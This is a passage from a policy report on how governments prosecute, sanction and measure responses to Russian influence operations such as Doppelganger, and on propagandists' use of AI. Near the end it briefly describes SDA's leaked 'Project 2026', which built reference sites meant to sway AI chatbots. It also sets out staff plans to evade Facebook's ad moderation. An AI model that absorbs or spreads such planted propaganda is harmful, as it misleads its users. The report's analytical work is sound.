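"None known" means that no public record shows one, so a sealed indictment would not appear here. The Doppelganger sanctions figure combines American, British and EU lists, which overlap heavily.

### When nobody knows who did it

Only the Slovak case stopped because investigators could not identify the maker. In every other case, they traced the operation at least to a company, a military or police unit, or particular employees.

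A cloned voice can be traced to the people behind it. Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received a call that imitated President Biden's voice and told them to save their vote for November. Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden* that Steven Kramer, an American political consultant, had paid a New Orleans magician $150 to create the recording. Kramer admitted his role about five weeks after the calls.

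He was easier to find than the maker of the Slovak video because he needed other people's help. The calls went through telephone companies, which keep records and must answer subpoenas, and the magician told his story to NBC News. Whoever released the Slovak video needed only a Telegram account and may have worked alone.

### Russia's ban on extradition

Article 61 of *The Constitution of the Russian Federation* provides that a citizen "may not be deported out of Russia or extradited to another state". Russia's criminal code and code of criminal procedure, both excerpted in the University of Nottingham's *Extradition*, also prohibit extraditing citizens. The ban covers the officials, contractors and technicians behind the Russian operations in the table, as long as they are Russian citizens and stay in Russia.

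Foreigners who work for Moscow are also fairly safe in Russia. Russian law allows their extradition but lets officials refuse if the act took place in Russia or is not a crime there. It forbids extraditing anyone to whom Russia has granted asylum because of a risk of political persecution. John Mark Dougan, the former Florida deputy sheriff, is a Russian citizen, so he has the full protection of Article 61.

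Russia's ban on extraditing its own citizens, in Article 61 of its constitution, is a common kind of rule. Baroness Chalker, a British minister, told a peer in 1995 that it was "not an unusual position to take" and that many EU countries had similar provisions, according to Hansard, the record of Britain's parliament. A country that refuses to extradite a citizen can prosecute the person at home instead. But if Russia prosecuted Ilya Gambashidze, the head of SDA, it would be charging a contractor for work that the presidential administration had ordered, so repealing Article 61 would probably change little.

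China bars the extradition of its citizens, and the United States has no extradition treaty with China, Iran or Russia. The people charged over the four operations can therefore avoid trial by staying in their own countries.

A Florida case comes close to isolating the effect of the defendants' location. In April 2023 a grand jury accused seven people of a single conspiracy. Four were Americans: Omali Yeshitela, Penny Hess and Jesse Nevel of the African People's Socialist Party, which leads the Uhuru movement, and Augustus Romain, a former member who had founded his own group. The other three were Aleksandr Ionov, the Moscow activist who had funded them, and two FSB officers, Yegor Popov and Aleksei Sukhodolov.

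At Ionov's request, the Americans had drafted a petition to the United Nations accusing the United States of genocide against African people, and toured four cities to promote it. Ionov promised $12,000 for the tour and sent $7,000. In 2022, again at his request, they protested outside offices of Meta, which he believed was allowing calls for violence against Russians. Yeshitela had told his colleagues years earlier that Ionov's organisation was clearly an instrument of the Russian government and that "this does not disturb us."

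In September 2024 the jury found all four defendants guilty of conspiring to act as agents of a foreign government without notifying the attorney general. It acquitted Yeshitela, Hess and Nevel of acting as agents, a charge that Romain did not face. The judge sentenced Romain to five years' probation and the others to three. In August 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the convictions and noted that Ionov, Popov and Sukhodolov "remain at large" (Pryor, 2026, *United States v. Romain*).

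Of the seven accused, only the four who were in the United States stood trial. Neither the law nor the evidence explains the difference, because prosecutors accused all seven of the same conspiracy and had much of the same evidence against each.

An espionage case in London had a similar division. Six Bulgarians living in Britain admitted spying for Russia or were convicted of it. *R v Roussev and others* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2025) records that the jury unanimously convicted the three who went to trial. The group's alleged handler, the Austrian businessman Jan Marsalek, had fled years before.

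### Operators who never need to travel

Two of the Internet Research Agency defendants travelled around the United States in 2014 to gather information for its work. A decade later, according to the US Department of Justice, RT employees managed Tenet from Moscow through fake personas and shell companies. Meliorator's operators did not need anyone in Minneapolis to run an account that claimed to belong to a resident of the city.

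Hackers also work from home, yet police sometimes catch them on holiday, so remote work can't be the whole explanation. The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026) counts three extraditions in about three months. Eckel's *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* describes Denis Obrezko, a former FSB employee who was arrested in Thailand and faces up to ten years in an American prison. Eckel adds that foreign police now detain Russian hackers relatively rarely and that Obrezko appears to have been careless.

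Swiss police arrested Vladislav Klyushin in 2021 when he arrived for a skiing holiday. He ran a Moscow technology company whose media-monitoring products the Russian presidential administration used. He worked in a field close to SDA's, but American prosecutors charged him with fraud and hacking, and a jury convicted him of trading on hacked company reports. Russia got him back in a prisoner exchange in August 2024, partway through a nine-year sentence.

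If arrests are rare even among hackers, the lack of arrests over the Russian influence operations in the table is less surprising. American prosecutors have charged only 15 people over these operations. The small number is part of the explanation, because all 15 know they have been charged, and chance and a little caution could be enough for so few people to avoid arrest.

Prosecutors also have to decide whether to keep a charge secret. On 24 February 2026, police in Bogotá, Colombia, arrested Denis Alimov, a Russian accused of plotting to murder or kidnap two dissidents. They acted on an Interpol Red Notice, which asks police worldwide to find a person and hold them for possible extradition. According to the U.S. Justice Department's *Man Arrested for Plotting With Others to Murder or Kidnap Two Victims* (2026), he had paid an accomplice about $60,000 and offered $1.5 million for each target.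 Prosecutors unsealed the latest indictment only after his arrest, then said they planned to seek his extradition.

Prosecutors announced the charges against the RT employees and the Internet Research Agency while the defendants were at large. Announcing charges lets a government warn voters about an operation before an election, but the accused then know not to travel, and the government loses much of its chance of arresting them.

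### Secret evidence

The Florida trial suggests that secrecy is a smaller obstacle than it may seem. FBI agents took messages from the iCloud accounts of the party members and Ionov, and a Russian-speaking agent explained Ionov's chats with his FSB handlers to the jury. She also presented evidence that Popov had supplied the money Ionov sent to Florida, and that the FSB had given Ionov a certificate of merit for his help. Another agent testified that after the Justice Department posted notice of the indictment, Ionov told Popov to get rid of the phones.

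The defendants argued that the chats were hearsay, meaning statements made outside court by people they could not question. Pryor rejected the argument because American rules let prosecutors use one conspirator's messages against another if the messages helped advance the plot. Prosecutors can therefore show a jury an intelligence officer's messages from an American company's records, without exposing a spy or an intercept.

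Prosecutors could probably build much of a Doppelganger case the same way, using the records the FBI obtained from Meta and OpenAI. Gambashidze's notes might be harder to use, because prosecutors would have to show that the notes are genuine and might have to explain how the FBI got them.

Secrecy is a more convincing explanation for the lack of charges over Meliorator, where the evidence of FSB involvement came from another agency's tip. It may also have prevented charges over the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. A ruling on classified material had already weakened the case against Concord.

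### Charges that do not fit

Kramer's trial lacked most of the usual obstacles. The state knew who he was, he came to court, and he admitted arranging the calls. The jury still acquitted him of all 22 charges in June 2025. Eleven were for voter suppression, each carrying up to seven years in prison, and 11 were for impersonating a candidate, each carrying up to one year.

Kramer's lawyers argued that neither law covered what he had done. The Democratic Party had not sanctioned the primary, so the lawyers called it a meaningless straw poll to which the voter suppression law did not apply. They also pointed out that Biden was not a declared candidate and that the message never named him. Ramer writes that the jurors apparently agreed. Juries do not have to explain an acquittal, however, and the jurors may also have believed Kramer's claim that he meant to warn people about AI.

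Regulators and private plaintiffs had more success, at least formally. The FCC, which regulates American telecommunications, imposed a $6 million penalty under a law against falsifying caller information (*Forfeiture Order*, 2024). The phone company that transmitted the calls agreed to pay $1 million. The League of Women Voters and three voters also sued, and in 2025 a judge recommended ruling for them on all four claims against Kramer (U.S. District Court, 2025).

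The court then ordered Kramer to pay the voters $22,500. He had not appeared to defend himself, so nobody tested the claims at trial. Insurance Journal (2025) reports that he told the Associated Press he had not responded because he was "already acquitted on 22 counts", and that he has refused to pay either the voters or the fine. An acquittal does not block a civil claim, which requires less proof. But if an American living in the United States can refuse to pay, a fine is even less likely to affect someone in Moscow.

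If an operator is abroad, prosecutors must also persuade a foreign court to extradite them. Most extradition treaties require the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and few countries make it a crime to fail to register as RT's agent. If Elena Afanasyeva travelled to a country without such a law, her lawyers could argue that the registration charge had no local equivalent and that the money laundering charge therefore failed as well. They could also call the case political, an objection that many treaties recognise. Interpol's constitution forbids it to take part in political matters, so a Red Notice might be harder to obtain.

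Poorly fitting charges are a serious obstacle in the Tenet case, even if the defendants travel. They matter less in the Internet Research Agency case, because some of the agency's staff are charged with bank fraud and identity theft, and less still for the Iranians accused of hacking and sending threats.

American law has a potentially suitable offence in section 951, the law used in Florida. It covers anyone who acts in the United States under a foreign government's direction without notifying the attorney general. Prosecutors in Florida did not have to prove that the defendants knew about the duty to notify, whereas under FARA they must prove a wilful violation.

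The defendants said they were Russia's allies, not its agents, because they had held the same opinions before they met Ionov. Pryor answered that shared opinions gave them a motive to accept Ionov's direction. He read "direction" as guidance, which is looser than control. Another appeals court has suggested a stricter test. Pryor's reading makes prosecution easier but could also apply to an activist who merely agrees to a sympathetic foreign official's requests.

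The court also found no violation of the First Amendment, reasoning that the law applies regardless of what an agent says and that an agent who has notified the government may say anything. That reasoning is persuasive for someone who knows a foreign government is in charge, as Yeshitela did, but less so for someone who has never heard of the duty to notify.

The conspiracy charge was also easier to prove than a charge of acting as an agent. Conspiracy requires an agreement and some step towards carrying it out, but the planned crime need not take place. That could help prosecutors charge a handler in Moscow together with a helper in Florida, though it would not bring the handler to court.

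### Immunity for officials

International law protects some officials from foreign courts, but the protection is limited. In 2002 the International Court of Justice held that a serving foreign minister cannot be tried abroad, and said that heads of state and government have the same protection. Accredited diplomats have a separate immunity in the country where they serve. Other officials can usually claim immunity only for official acts, and lawyers disagree about whether that covers crimes committed secretly on another country's territory.

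Sergei Kiriyenko, the Kremlin official who oversaw Doppelganger, might claim immunity on the grounds that his instructions were official acts. An SDA translator would have a much weaker claim because she works for a private company. To support Kiriyenko's claim, Russia would have to acknowledge an operation that it denies.

Immunity has not stopped prosecutors from accusing intelligence officers. The U.S. Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens Convicted of Conspiring to Act as Illegal Agents* names Popov and Sukhodolov as indicted FSB officers who supervised Ionov. In September 2026, American prosecutors charged five people over an alleged assassination network, and Meduza's *U.S. uncovers network that plotted assassinations of Russian ‘dissidents’* (2026) lists an FSB officer among the suspects. None of the accused officials in the table has come to court to claim immunity, so immunity doesn't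 explain any of the outcomes listed there.

### Quicker tools

The operators are unlikely to come to court, so charging them may seem to add little once a government has sanctioned them and seized their domains.

The best explanation for the lack of public charges over Doppelganger is the difficulty of proving a case at trial. The FBI's affidavit argued that there was probable cause, which is enough for an indictment, but to win at trial prosecutors would also have to prove what each person knew and did.

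The department's February 2025 policy change on foreign agents cannot explain the decision. Officials had already had five months to bring charges, and the new policy did not restrict sanctions cases. But it did disband the FBI team that investigated foreign influence, which may have made later charges less likely.

Britain has also chosen to sanction dozens of SDA employees and has not announced charges against any of them, although its offence of foreign interference carries up to 14 years in prison. A minister sanctioned 49 people in one day, while prosecutors would need to prepare a separate case against each person.

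Sanctions can also make a trial less likely. A public listing warns its target, as an announced charge does, and a travel ban keeps the person out of the countries most willing to arrest them. A government that wants to try an SDA employee might have a better chance if it charged the person secretly and issued a visa.

### Arrests in third countries

The clearest exception is in Angola, where police arrested two Russians, political consultant Igor Ratchin and translator Lev Lakshtanov, in August 2025. Prosecutors accused the men of stirring up protests, running a disinformation campaign and trying to interfere in the 2027 presidential election. They also linked them to Africa Politology, which Angolan authorities describe as a political network that grew out of the Wagner mercenary group.

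Two Russians went on trial in Angola in March 2026. Prosecutors alleged that the men had paid local journalists and experts more than $24,000 to spread pro-Russian and anti-government content, according to Graphic Online's *Two Russians handed down jail terms for terrorism and spying in Angola*, a republished BBC report. The men denied any connection to Wagner or the Russian state and said they were planning a Russian cultural centre.

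In July the court convicted Ratchin and Lakshtanov on four of 11 charges: terrorism, espionage, criminal association and illegally keeping currency. Ratchin received 11 years and Lakshtanov eight. An Angolan sports journalist, Amor Carlos Tomé, received a suspended two-year sentence, and the court acquitted Francisco Oliveira, a political activist. Prosecutors appealed at once, so the verdicts may change.

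Ratchin and Lakshtanov could be arrested because their alleged work, unlike writing comments in Moscow, required them to meet politicians and pay local people. Lakshtanov said he had lived and worked in Angola for nearly four decades.

allAfrica's *Angola's Russia Spy Trial Signals a New Phase of Information Warfare* (2026), an analysis by Wellington Muzengeza, treats the case as a turning point, because concern about political interference in Africa had "rarely translated into prosecution". That is true, but the trial is a poor model. The prosecutor refused to read the indictment aloud, though the hearings were public. The BBC found apparent factual errors in it and got no explanation. The court also refused to call several politicians whom the defence wanted as witnesses.

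The prosecutors' most serious accusation, that the defendants helped to organise deadly unrest in 2025, is also the most disputed. The interior ministry counted 22 deaths. Citizen Digital's *Angola jails two Russians following deadly unrest* reports that prosecutors also accused the Russians of "preparing a coup d'etat". Many Angolan activists insist that the protests were spontaneous. A government facing an election has an obvious reason to blame foreigners for public anger, and a conviction for terrorism does little to show whether the men ran covert propaganda.

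Other arrests in Africa have ended without a conviction. Libyan authorities detained the Russian political operative Maksim Shugalei and his interpreter in 2019 on suspicion of meddling in the country's politics, and released them after about a year and a half. Chad arrested both men in September 2024 and returned them to Russia within two months. Moscow had campaigned for their release, and the Russian constitution promises citizens protection abroad and safety from extradition. Lawyers for the defendants in Angola have asked for their clients to be transferred to Russia under agreements between the two countries, but the BBC could not establish whether the court had agreed.

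Even a suspect who is detained for a long time may never stand trial in the country seeking to try him. Eckel reports in *Brazil Orders Russian Man Who Spent Years As 'Deep-Cover' Agent* that a Brazilian judge ordered the deportation of an alleged Russian spy who had built a false identity to infiltrate organisations in the United States and the Netherlands. American prosecutors had also charged him. The arresting country decides what happens to the suspect, and it has its own relations with Moscow to consider.

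### Trials without the defendant

If the accused will not come, some courts can try them in their absence (in absentia). In *Crosby v. United States* (1993), the US Supreme Court held that the federal rules forbid a trial to begin without the defendant, although it may continue if the defendant flees partway through. English judges may try someone who has deliberately absconded, but only with great caution. France, the Netherlands and many other European countries allow such trials more readily.

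A Paris court tried a man in his absence in a case close to influence operations. In October 2025 it convicted four Bulgarians over red handprints painted on a Holocaust memorial. French investigators regarded the vandalism as part of a Russian attempt to divide the public. The court sentenced one of the four, Mircho Angelov, to three years in prison while he was still at large. The other three were in court.

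The main objection to trying defendants in their absence is that the court hears only part of the evidence. The defendant cannot answer a witness, correct a mistaken identity or tell a lawyer which documents to look for. He may not know about the trial. Governments could also use easy convictions for publicity, without having to defend their evidence against a determined opponent.

Defenders of trials in absentia reply that a person who knows about a trial and chooses to stay away should not be able to stop it. A trial also records testimony while witnesses still remember what happened. Judges have to examine the evidence and give reasons, which is more than a minister does for a sanctions listing.

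European law allows trials in absentia but also protects the defendant's right to be heard. In *Sejdovic v. Italy* (2006), the European Court of Human Rights held that someone convicted in absentia must be able to get a new hearing on the facts and the law, unless they had given up the right to appear or tried to escape justice. A 2016 EU directive requires member states to offer a new trial or an equivalent remedy if the defendant was not properly informed of the trial. These protections make a conviction in absentia closer to a provisional judgment until the defendant has had a chance to contest it.

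A case in Montenegro supports both sides of the debate over trials in absentia. In 2019 a court there convicted two alleged Russian military intelligence officers in absentia of helping to plot a coup around the 2016 parliamentary election. An appeals court overturned the verdict in 2021, and the retrial ended in acquittals in 2024. The first judgment was unreliable, but the appeal corrected it.

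Dutch judges tried four men in their absence over the missile that destroyed Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 above Ukraine in 2014. In 2022 they convicted three of murder and acquitted the fourth, Oleg Pulatov, the only one who had sent lawyers. An absent defendant can therefore win, but the others may have lost a lot by having nobody to argue for them.

Doppelganger might suit this kind of trial better than most operations. Gambashidze's conversation with his American relative shows that he follows what foreign governments say about him, so he could hardly claim not to know about a well-publicised trial. Most of the evidence against him is already public. A French court could consider the copied newspaper sites under trademark law without deciding whether the articles were true.

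German law generally requires defendants to be present at their criminal trials, with exceptions mainly for minor offences. A German court would therefore probably have to wait for Gambashidze to arrive before trying him.

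## Judging whether the action worked

Governments usually announce how many domains they have seized or how many people they have sanctioned, but those figures don't measure what happened to the operation afterwards. Convictions are no better a measure, because so few of the accused come to court. Judging whether the action worked requires deciding what it was meant to achieve and then comparing the operation before and after.

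### What success would look like

Officials may want to stop an operation, raise its cost, warn the people it targets or deter others from running one. A seizure that fails to stop an operation may still make it more expensive, so each aim needs its own measure.

| Aim | Measure | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the operation | Articles, posts and advertisements published per week, at old and new addresses combined | Researchers can count only the sites and accounts they find |
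| Raise its cost | Money and staff time spent per real reader | Only the operators know these figures, unless their files leak |
| Warn the public | How many of the targeted people see the warning, and whether they then believe the false story less | This requires surveys, including people who saw no warning |
| Deter others | Staff who resign, suppliers who refuse work, plans that operators abandon | An operation that never started leaves little trace |

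Miguel, Sessa and Alaphilippe (2024), writing for the research group EU DisinfoLab, used similar categories to assess two years of responses to Doppelganger. They concluded that takedowns and sanctions had produced "slowdowns rather than shutdowns" and that nobody had achieved deterrence. They wrote in May 2024, before the American domain seizures, and did not quantify the slowdown.

### What a sound comparison needs

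Propagandists publish more before an election and less after it, so a drop in output after a seizure may have nothing to do with the seizure. A sound evaluation uses the same measure for weeks before and after the action, counts replacement sites, and continues long enough to detect any recovery in output. It also needs a comparison group that the action did not affect, to show what would have happened anyway.

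In *Censorship in Democracy*, Caesmann, Goldzycher and colleagues (2024) studied the EU's ban on RT and Sputnik in March 2022. They collected 775,616 English-language tweets about the war in Ukraine and compared users in five EU countries with a comparison group in Switzerland and Britain, where both outlets were still legal. News from the front would affect the conversation in all seven countries, so the researchers could attribute a change that appeared only in the EU to the ban. They scored each tweet by whether its language was closer to that of Russian or Ukrainian government accounts.

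The average pro-Russian slant fell by 63% among users who had previously replied to or shared the banned outlets, and by 17% among everyone else. But the effect on the users who had engaged with the outlets faded within days, and in the second week the researchers could no longer distinguish it from zero. The most active sharers of pro-Russian material did not cut back, and a few may have posted more. The study ended after two weeks because Britain then introduced its own ban, which removed most of the comparison group.

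The best measurements of a domain seizure's effect come from a different crime, the sale of denial-of-service attacks, which knock websites offline. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025) examines two waves of police seizures of websites that sell these attacks. After the first wave, visits to the seized addresses fell from 20,000–25,000 a day to about 2,500 within two weeks. Replacement addresses then attracted about 5,000 visits a day, at most about a quarter of the earlier traffic. The second wave cut visits to the replacements by 70%, but traffic recovered in about two weeks.

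Seizing a web address probably hurts a propaganda site less than it hurts an attack service. Customers of an attack service look for it themselves, and some give up when the address stops working. Doppelganger's readers mostly followed links that the operators distributed, so the operators could put a new address in the next link.

Nobody has published comparable visitor counts for Doppelganger. The FBI may have some, because it redirected the seized domains to its own servers and could have counted the visitors who still arrived. Releasing those figures would show how large an audience the seizure interrupted.

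### Doppelganger after the September 2024 seizures

The operators replaced part of the network within a day. DFRLab's *Doppelganger websites persist one month following US government seizures* (2024) identifies twelve new sites from that day. They had the same names as seized sites but different endings, such as rrn.so for rrn.media, and used the same Google Analytics accounts to track visitors. All but one used Namecheap, which the FBI had just ordered to redirect several of the old addresses.

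DFRLab counted the articles using the page lists that the sites published for search engines. The daily number of articles did not fall after the seizures. By the end of September, RRN had more than 31,000 articles, counting each translation separately. The other sites had between 1,080 and 1,242 each.

The seizure therefore failed by the first measure in the table. It also added little to the operators' costs. They had paid Namecheap about $18 per domain that summer, so twelve new domains would have cost just over $200 and taken a day's work.

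The effect on readers is less clear. DFRLab found no evidence that the new sites attracted wide engagement on social media, and X had suspended many of the accounts linked to them. But DFRLab had no readership figures from before the seizures, and the audience may have been small all along.

The copied newspaper sites were disrupted more. *Illegal Russian Influence Operations Continue Despite Sanctions* (Nazari, 2024) tracked the X accounts that posted links to them. For several months in 2024, the accounts kept posting links that did not lead to the fake articles. The links began working again at the end of November. The accounts averaged 18 posts a day in early November, posted more than 200 on 24 November and then averaged 62 a day until 4 December. Meanwhile, somebody registered new domains for the copies, including a fake *Spiegel* address on 29 November.

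This was the longest interruption in the published evidence, and a simple count of posts would not have shown it. Its cause is unknown. Nazari does not attribute it to the American seizures and wonders whether the contractors were lazy.

About a third of the 959 posts that Nazari found in those weeks had no link to a Doppelganger site. They carried an image or video, or linked to a genuine news article, so a domain seizure would not have affected them. The 959 posts had 4.1 million views in total by X's count, but SDA may have used bots to inflate the number.

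DomainTools' *Doppelgänger / RRN Disinformation Infrastructure Ecosystem 2026* (2026) covers a longer period. The company, which tracks web addresses, analysed 48 domains connected with the network and found that the operators had registered them in two bursts, in mid-2022 and September 2024. The second burst followed the seizures but also preceded the American election. The operators reused seized names, which suggests that replacing the lost domains was at least one motive. Somebody was still maintaining RRN's publishing system in 2025, and the site had a Turkish address in 2026.

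The operators again bought many of these domains through American companies, so the FBI could probably have seized them too. The FBI does not appear to have announced a second round of seizures against Doppelganger. Judging by the figures for the attack services, repeated seizures would probably have interrupted traffic each time, though perhaps only for a couple of weeks.

No similar follow-up appears to exist for Meliorator, so nobody has shown publicly whether its operators rebuilt the bot farm elsewhere. Meliorator's two domains were probably harder to replace than a news site's address, because 968 accounts depended on them for email and X also suspended those accounts.

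### The advertisements SDA placed while under sanctions

The best test of the sanctions is *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025), which used thousands of files leaked from SDA to find out whether the company could still advertise on Facebook after governments had sanctioned it. The researchers work for AI Forensics, Check First and Reset Tech, which investigate online platforms.

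The leak included 452 cartoons by SDA's artists and their creation dates. The researchers compared the cartoons with images from 6,220 Doppelganger advertisements they had already collected. They used perceptual hashing, which gives similar images similar digital fingerprints, so a new border or a small edit does not hide a match. They found 76 of the cartoons in 360 advertisements. About two-thirds of these cartoons appeared in an advertisement within a week of their creation.

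On 3 April 2024, two weeks after OFAC put SDA on the US sanctions list, Meta showed two of these advertisements to about 20,000 French users. SDA's artists had drawn the cartoons in them the day before. An outsider would have had little time to find and copy the cartoons, so this is strong evidence that SDA was still using the platform.

The evidence about money is weaker, because Meta does not publish exact prices for these advertisements. Bouchaud and colleagues made their estimate in three steps:

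1. They took 480 screenshots of SDA's advertising accounts from May to July 2022 and calculated an average price of $3.22 per thousand views.
2. They found about 8,000 Doppelganger advertisements from August 2023 onwards, with Meta's figures for how many people in the EU had seen each one.
3. They multiplied the two, assuming that prices had not changed since 2022.

By this method, Meta received about $330,000 after the EU sanctioned SDA in July 2023, including about $138,000 after the American listing. The study's click figures are rough, since it estimates 123,000 clicks on the links in its summary and 192,000 in its analysis. The totals leave out any advertisements the researchers missed and some countries, such as the United States.

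SDA spent an estimated average of about $29,000 a month from January to March 2024 and about $32,000 a month from April to July, so its spending did not fall after the American listing. The listing may still have had an effect, because the European Parliament elections in June gave SDA a reason to spend more. The researchers also assumed constant prices, so their estimate cannot show whether reaching each person had become more expensive.

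Sanctions did little here because they depend on companies recognising the customer. In 2022 SDA used at least 170 fake accounts to reach Germans and Italians. Later advertisements named their sponsor as "Fake", a single full stop or a randomly generated person. The listing obliged Meta to refuse SDA's money but did not help it identify which advertisers were SDA. The leaked files do not show how the payments got through.

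Meta's own moderation gave SDA more trouble. In minutes from June 2024, an employee reported that political advertising had become impossible in Germany but that "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. The team discussed using images without links, photographs of celebrities and videos of cats, and wanted to work out how much politics an advertisement could safely contain.

These minutes are some of the best evidence that anyone made SDA's work harder, because the staff were describing a problem to each other and had no client to impress. In the published extracts, the staff blame Facebook's restrictions and do not mention sanctions. The sanctions may still have helped indirectly. In its report for early 2024, Meta acknowledged that SDA was under American and EU sanctions and described its efforts to block the network's accounts, advertisements and links.

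### What cheap content means for seizures

How much a seizure hurts operators depends on how hard it is for them to replace what they lost. AI has made a propaganda site's articles much easier to replace.

*Generative propaganda* (Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, 2025) measured this at DC Weekly, a site that posed as an American news outlet and helped spread the false story about the Ukrainian president's yachts. Until September 2023 its operators mostly copied articles from RT and from *The Gateway Pundit*, a partisan American site. On about 20 September they began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite articles from Fox News and Russian state media. The researchers could date the change because the operators accidentally published some of the model's notes, including a comment that an article favoured Republicans and portrayed Democrats negatively. The operators also had the model score stories for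 importance, probably to help choose which to use.

The researchers collected 22,889 articles published between April and November 2023. After the site adopted AI, its output was 2.4 times as high as in the busier part of the earlier period. The researchers chose that baseline because the site had slowed down in the two months before the change, and comparing with those months would have exaggerated the effect. The range of topics also widened, with more articles on guns, crime and international news. The researchers could not rule out that the operators had made another change at the same time, such as hiring staff.

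They then asked 880 American adults to read articles about the war in Ukraine, using ten from before the change and ten from after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. Readers also found the site about equally credible in both periods.

The finding suggests that AI let the operators publish more without an obvious loss of persuasiveness, but did not make the articles more persuasive. The participants had agreed to read an article for a survey, so the result does not show how many people would have found the site or finished a story there. GPT-3 is also far weaker than the models available in 2026.

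After the BBC exposed DC Weekly in December 2023, the operators quickly created several similar sites. Articles were easy to produce even before AI, since anyone can copy them, and Doppelganger's operators filled their replacement sites partly by moving old articles across. With AI, operators can also produce text that has whatever slant they want and that a search engine won't identify as copied.

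The practice has since grown. TechNadu's *CopyCop Expands Russian Disinformation Campaigns with 300 New Fake Websites in 2025* reports that CopyCop, the network linked to John Mark Dougan, ran language models on its own servers, as the Center for Geopolitical Expertise did, so no AI company could cut off its access.

Investigators gain little by seizing only a site's address, because operators can replace it faster than they can rebuild an audience, a set of established social media accounts, an advertising account or a reliable way to pay suppliers. A seizure would probably disrupt the operation more if platforms removed its accounts and advertisements on the same day, before the operators could use them to announce a new address.

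### Operations in 2025 and 2026

SDA expanded its work while under American, British and EU sanctions. Before Hungary's parliamentary election in April 2026, The Insider reported that Russian networks were supporting Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and attacking his main rival, Péter Magyar. The networks claimed that Magyar would raise prices and take Hungary into the war on Ukraine's side. Groups linked to the Russian presidential administration and to the GRU took part.

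Armenia voted that June. The Insider found that Andrey Perla, whom Britain had sanctioned in 2024, was helping to coordinate disinformation there. SDA reported to the Kremlin about a website called Yerevan First, which published material against Armenia's leaders. Pro-Kremlin networks also spread false claims about Prime Minister Nikol Pashinyan's health and an approaching war with Russia. In Israel, SDA set up pseudo-expert organisations to pose as independent sources. One of the campaign's main themes was that Western weapons for Ukraine were reaching Hamas.

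SDA's methods had also changed. *Russia's wiki warfare tries to distort reality, documents show* (Baker and Bengani, 2026) describes leaked plans for a network of Wikipedia-style reference sites, media outlets and fake think tanks, intended to influence both people and AI chatbots. The company called it Project 2026. According to Media.am, an Armenian site that covers the media, SDA claimed in its reports for that year that it had edited more than 50,000 pages on its Wikipedia clone and made hundreds of videos and other materials with AI.

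Leaked files described by VSquare suggest that SDA and Russia's presidential administration were involved in a street provocation for which a Serbian court convicted three men. The court found that Russian intelligence had directed the men in order to incite unrest and intolerance. As in the Paris case over the painted handprints, only the helpers were within reach of a court.

The June 2024 minutes suggest that Western pressure on advertising pushed SDA away from copied newspapers, since staff discussed abandoning the copied sites because of Facebook's restrictions. The case is weaker that Western pressure also pushed SDA towards reference sites and street provocations. Russian agents were already painting Stars of David in Paris in 2023, and any propagandist would have noticed by 2026 that many people get their information from chatbots.

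These cases suggest that sanctions do little to deter influence operations. SDA continued working after three rounds of British sanctions against it and its staff. CopyCop launched its 300 new sites in the year after OFAC sanctioned the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, which American officials accused of financing a similar network. But nobody can observe contractors who decided not to enter the business. The sanctions on large numbers of junior staff are also recent, and any effect on recruitment may take years to appear.

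Researchers could look for that effect in SDA's leaked files. They include internal correspondence from 2026, which might show whether employees resigned, asked for more money or worried about travel after Britain listed them. Nobody appears to have published such an analysis.

### Whether exposure helps the operators

SDA has to please the Kremlin officials who pay for its work, and they cannot easily tell whether it has changed anyone's mind in France or Germany. If a Western report calls the operation dangerous, SDA can show them the report as evidence that its work is having an effect.

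The leaked files show that from September 2023, SDA's monitoring team gathered foreign mentions of Doppelganger for a report on the company's activities. Bouchaud and colleagues also describe an internal note that used Western countermeasures to assess the campaign. It began with Meta's statement that Facebook had identified more than 40 million misleading posts in European countries in six months. For one fact-checking organisation in each of four countries, it then gave the share of posts from January to September 2023 that concerned SDA's material. The note concluded that the campaign had succeeded in France and Germany and recommended expanding it to Italy and Spain.

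Fact-checks are poor evidence of an operation's influence. Fact-checkers often choose a false story because it is new or easy to disprove, so their choices are a weak guide to what most people read. But counting fact-checks lets a contractor present each published correction as a result.

*Beyond Operation Doppelgänger* (Pamment and Tsurtsumia, 2025), a study published by Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, examined more than 3,000 of the leaked documents. It concluded that others had overestimated the campaign's impact and that countermeasures had not had the intended effects. SDA had instead exploited the countermeasures to strengthen its own position.

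Thomas Rid, a professor at Johns Hopkins University who also studied the files, argues that repeated exposure kept the operation going and made it stronger. He set out his analysis in a *Foreign Affairs* article, "The Lies Russia Tells Itself", and discussed it on a podcast (Jurecic, Rid and Patja, 2024). As the article's title suggests, SDA's reports may mislead the Kremlin as well as Western readers.

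Another Russian campaign, Operation Overload, seeks this attention. RSN's *A Pro-Russia Disinformation Campaign Is Using Free AI Tools* describes how the campaign emails its fakes to hundreds of newsrooms and fact-checkers and asks them to investigate. Even a debunking shows the fake to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

The files clearly show that SDA used exposure to promote itself, but it is harder to show that the Kremlin kept paying because of it. An internal recommendation to expand is not a budget decision, and SDA had many other figures to show its clients. It claimed to have produced 33.9 million comments in the first four months of 2024, according to CEPA's *We're Winning, Say Russia's Fake News Manufacturers*. That is about 280,000 a day, which would require heavy automation or loose counting. SDA could still have impressed its clients with figures like these if Western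 researchers had ignored Doppelganger.

A leaked email about Armenia shows the same habit. The sender, using the name of the public relations pioneer Edward Bernays, told the Kremlin official Sofia Zakharova of "success in Armenia". JAMnews' *Leak reveals secret documents on Russia’s hybrid attacks against Armenia* reports that the accompanying document claimed about 10.6 million views for a fake corruption story and 1.1 million for the material debunking it. Armenia has about three million people, so the first figure must include many repeat views, foreign readers or bots. But if the ratio is roughly right, most people who saw the story never saw the correction.

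### The case for exposure

Exposure gave platforms and the owners of copied brands the information they needed to act. Miguel and colleagues list several domains that their rightful owners recovered after the campaign became public. *Süddeutsche Zeitung* won sueddeutsche.me in 2022 through international arbitration for trademark disputes, and *Le Monde* recovered a copied domain the same way in 2023. Neither newspaper had to prove who was behind the site or whether that person was under sanctions. But the *Süddeutsche* case took about two months, and an operator can buy a replacement domain in minutes.

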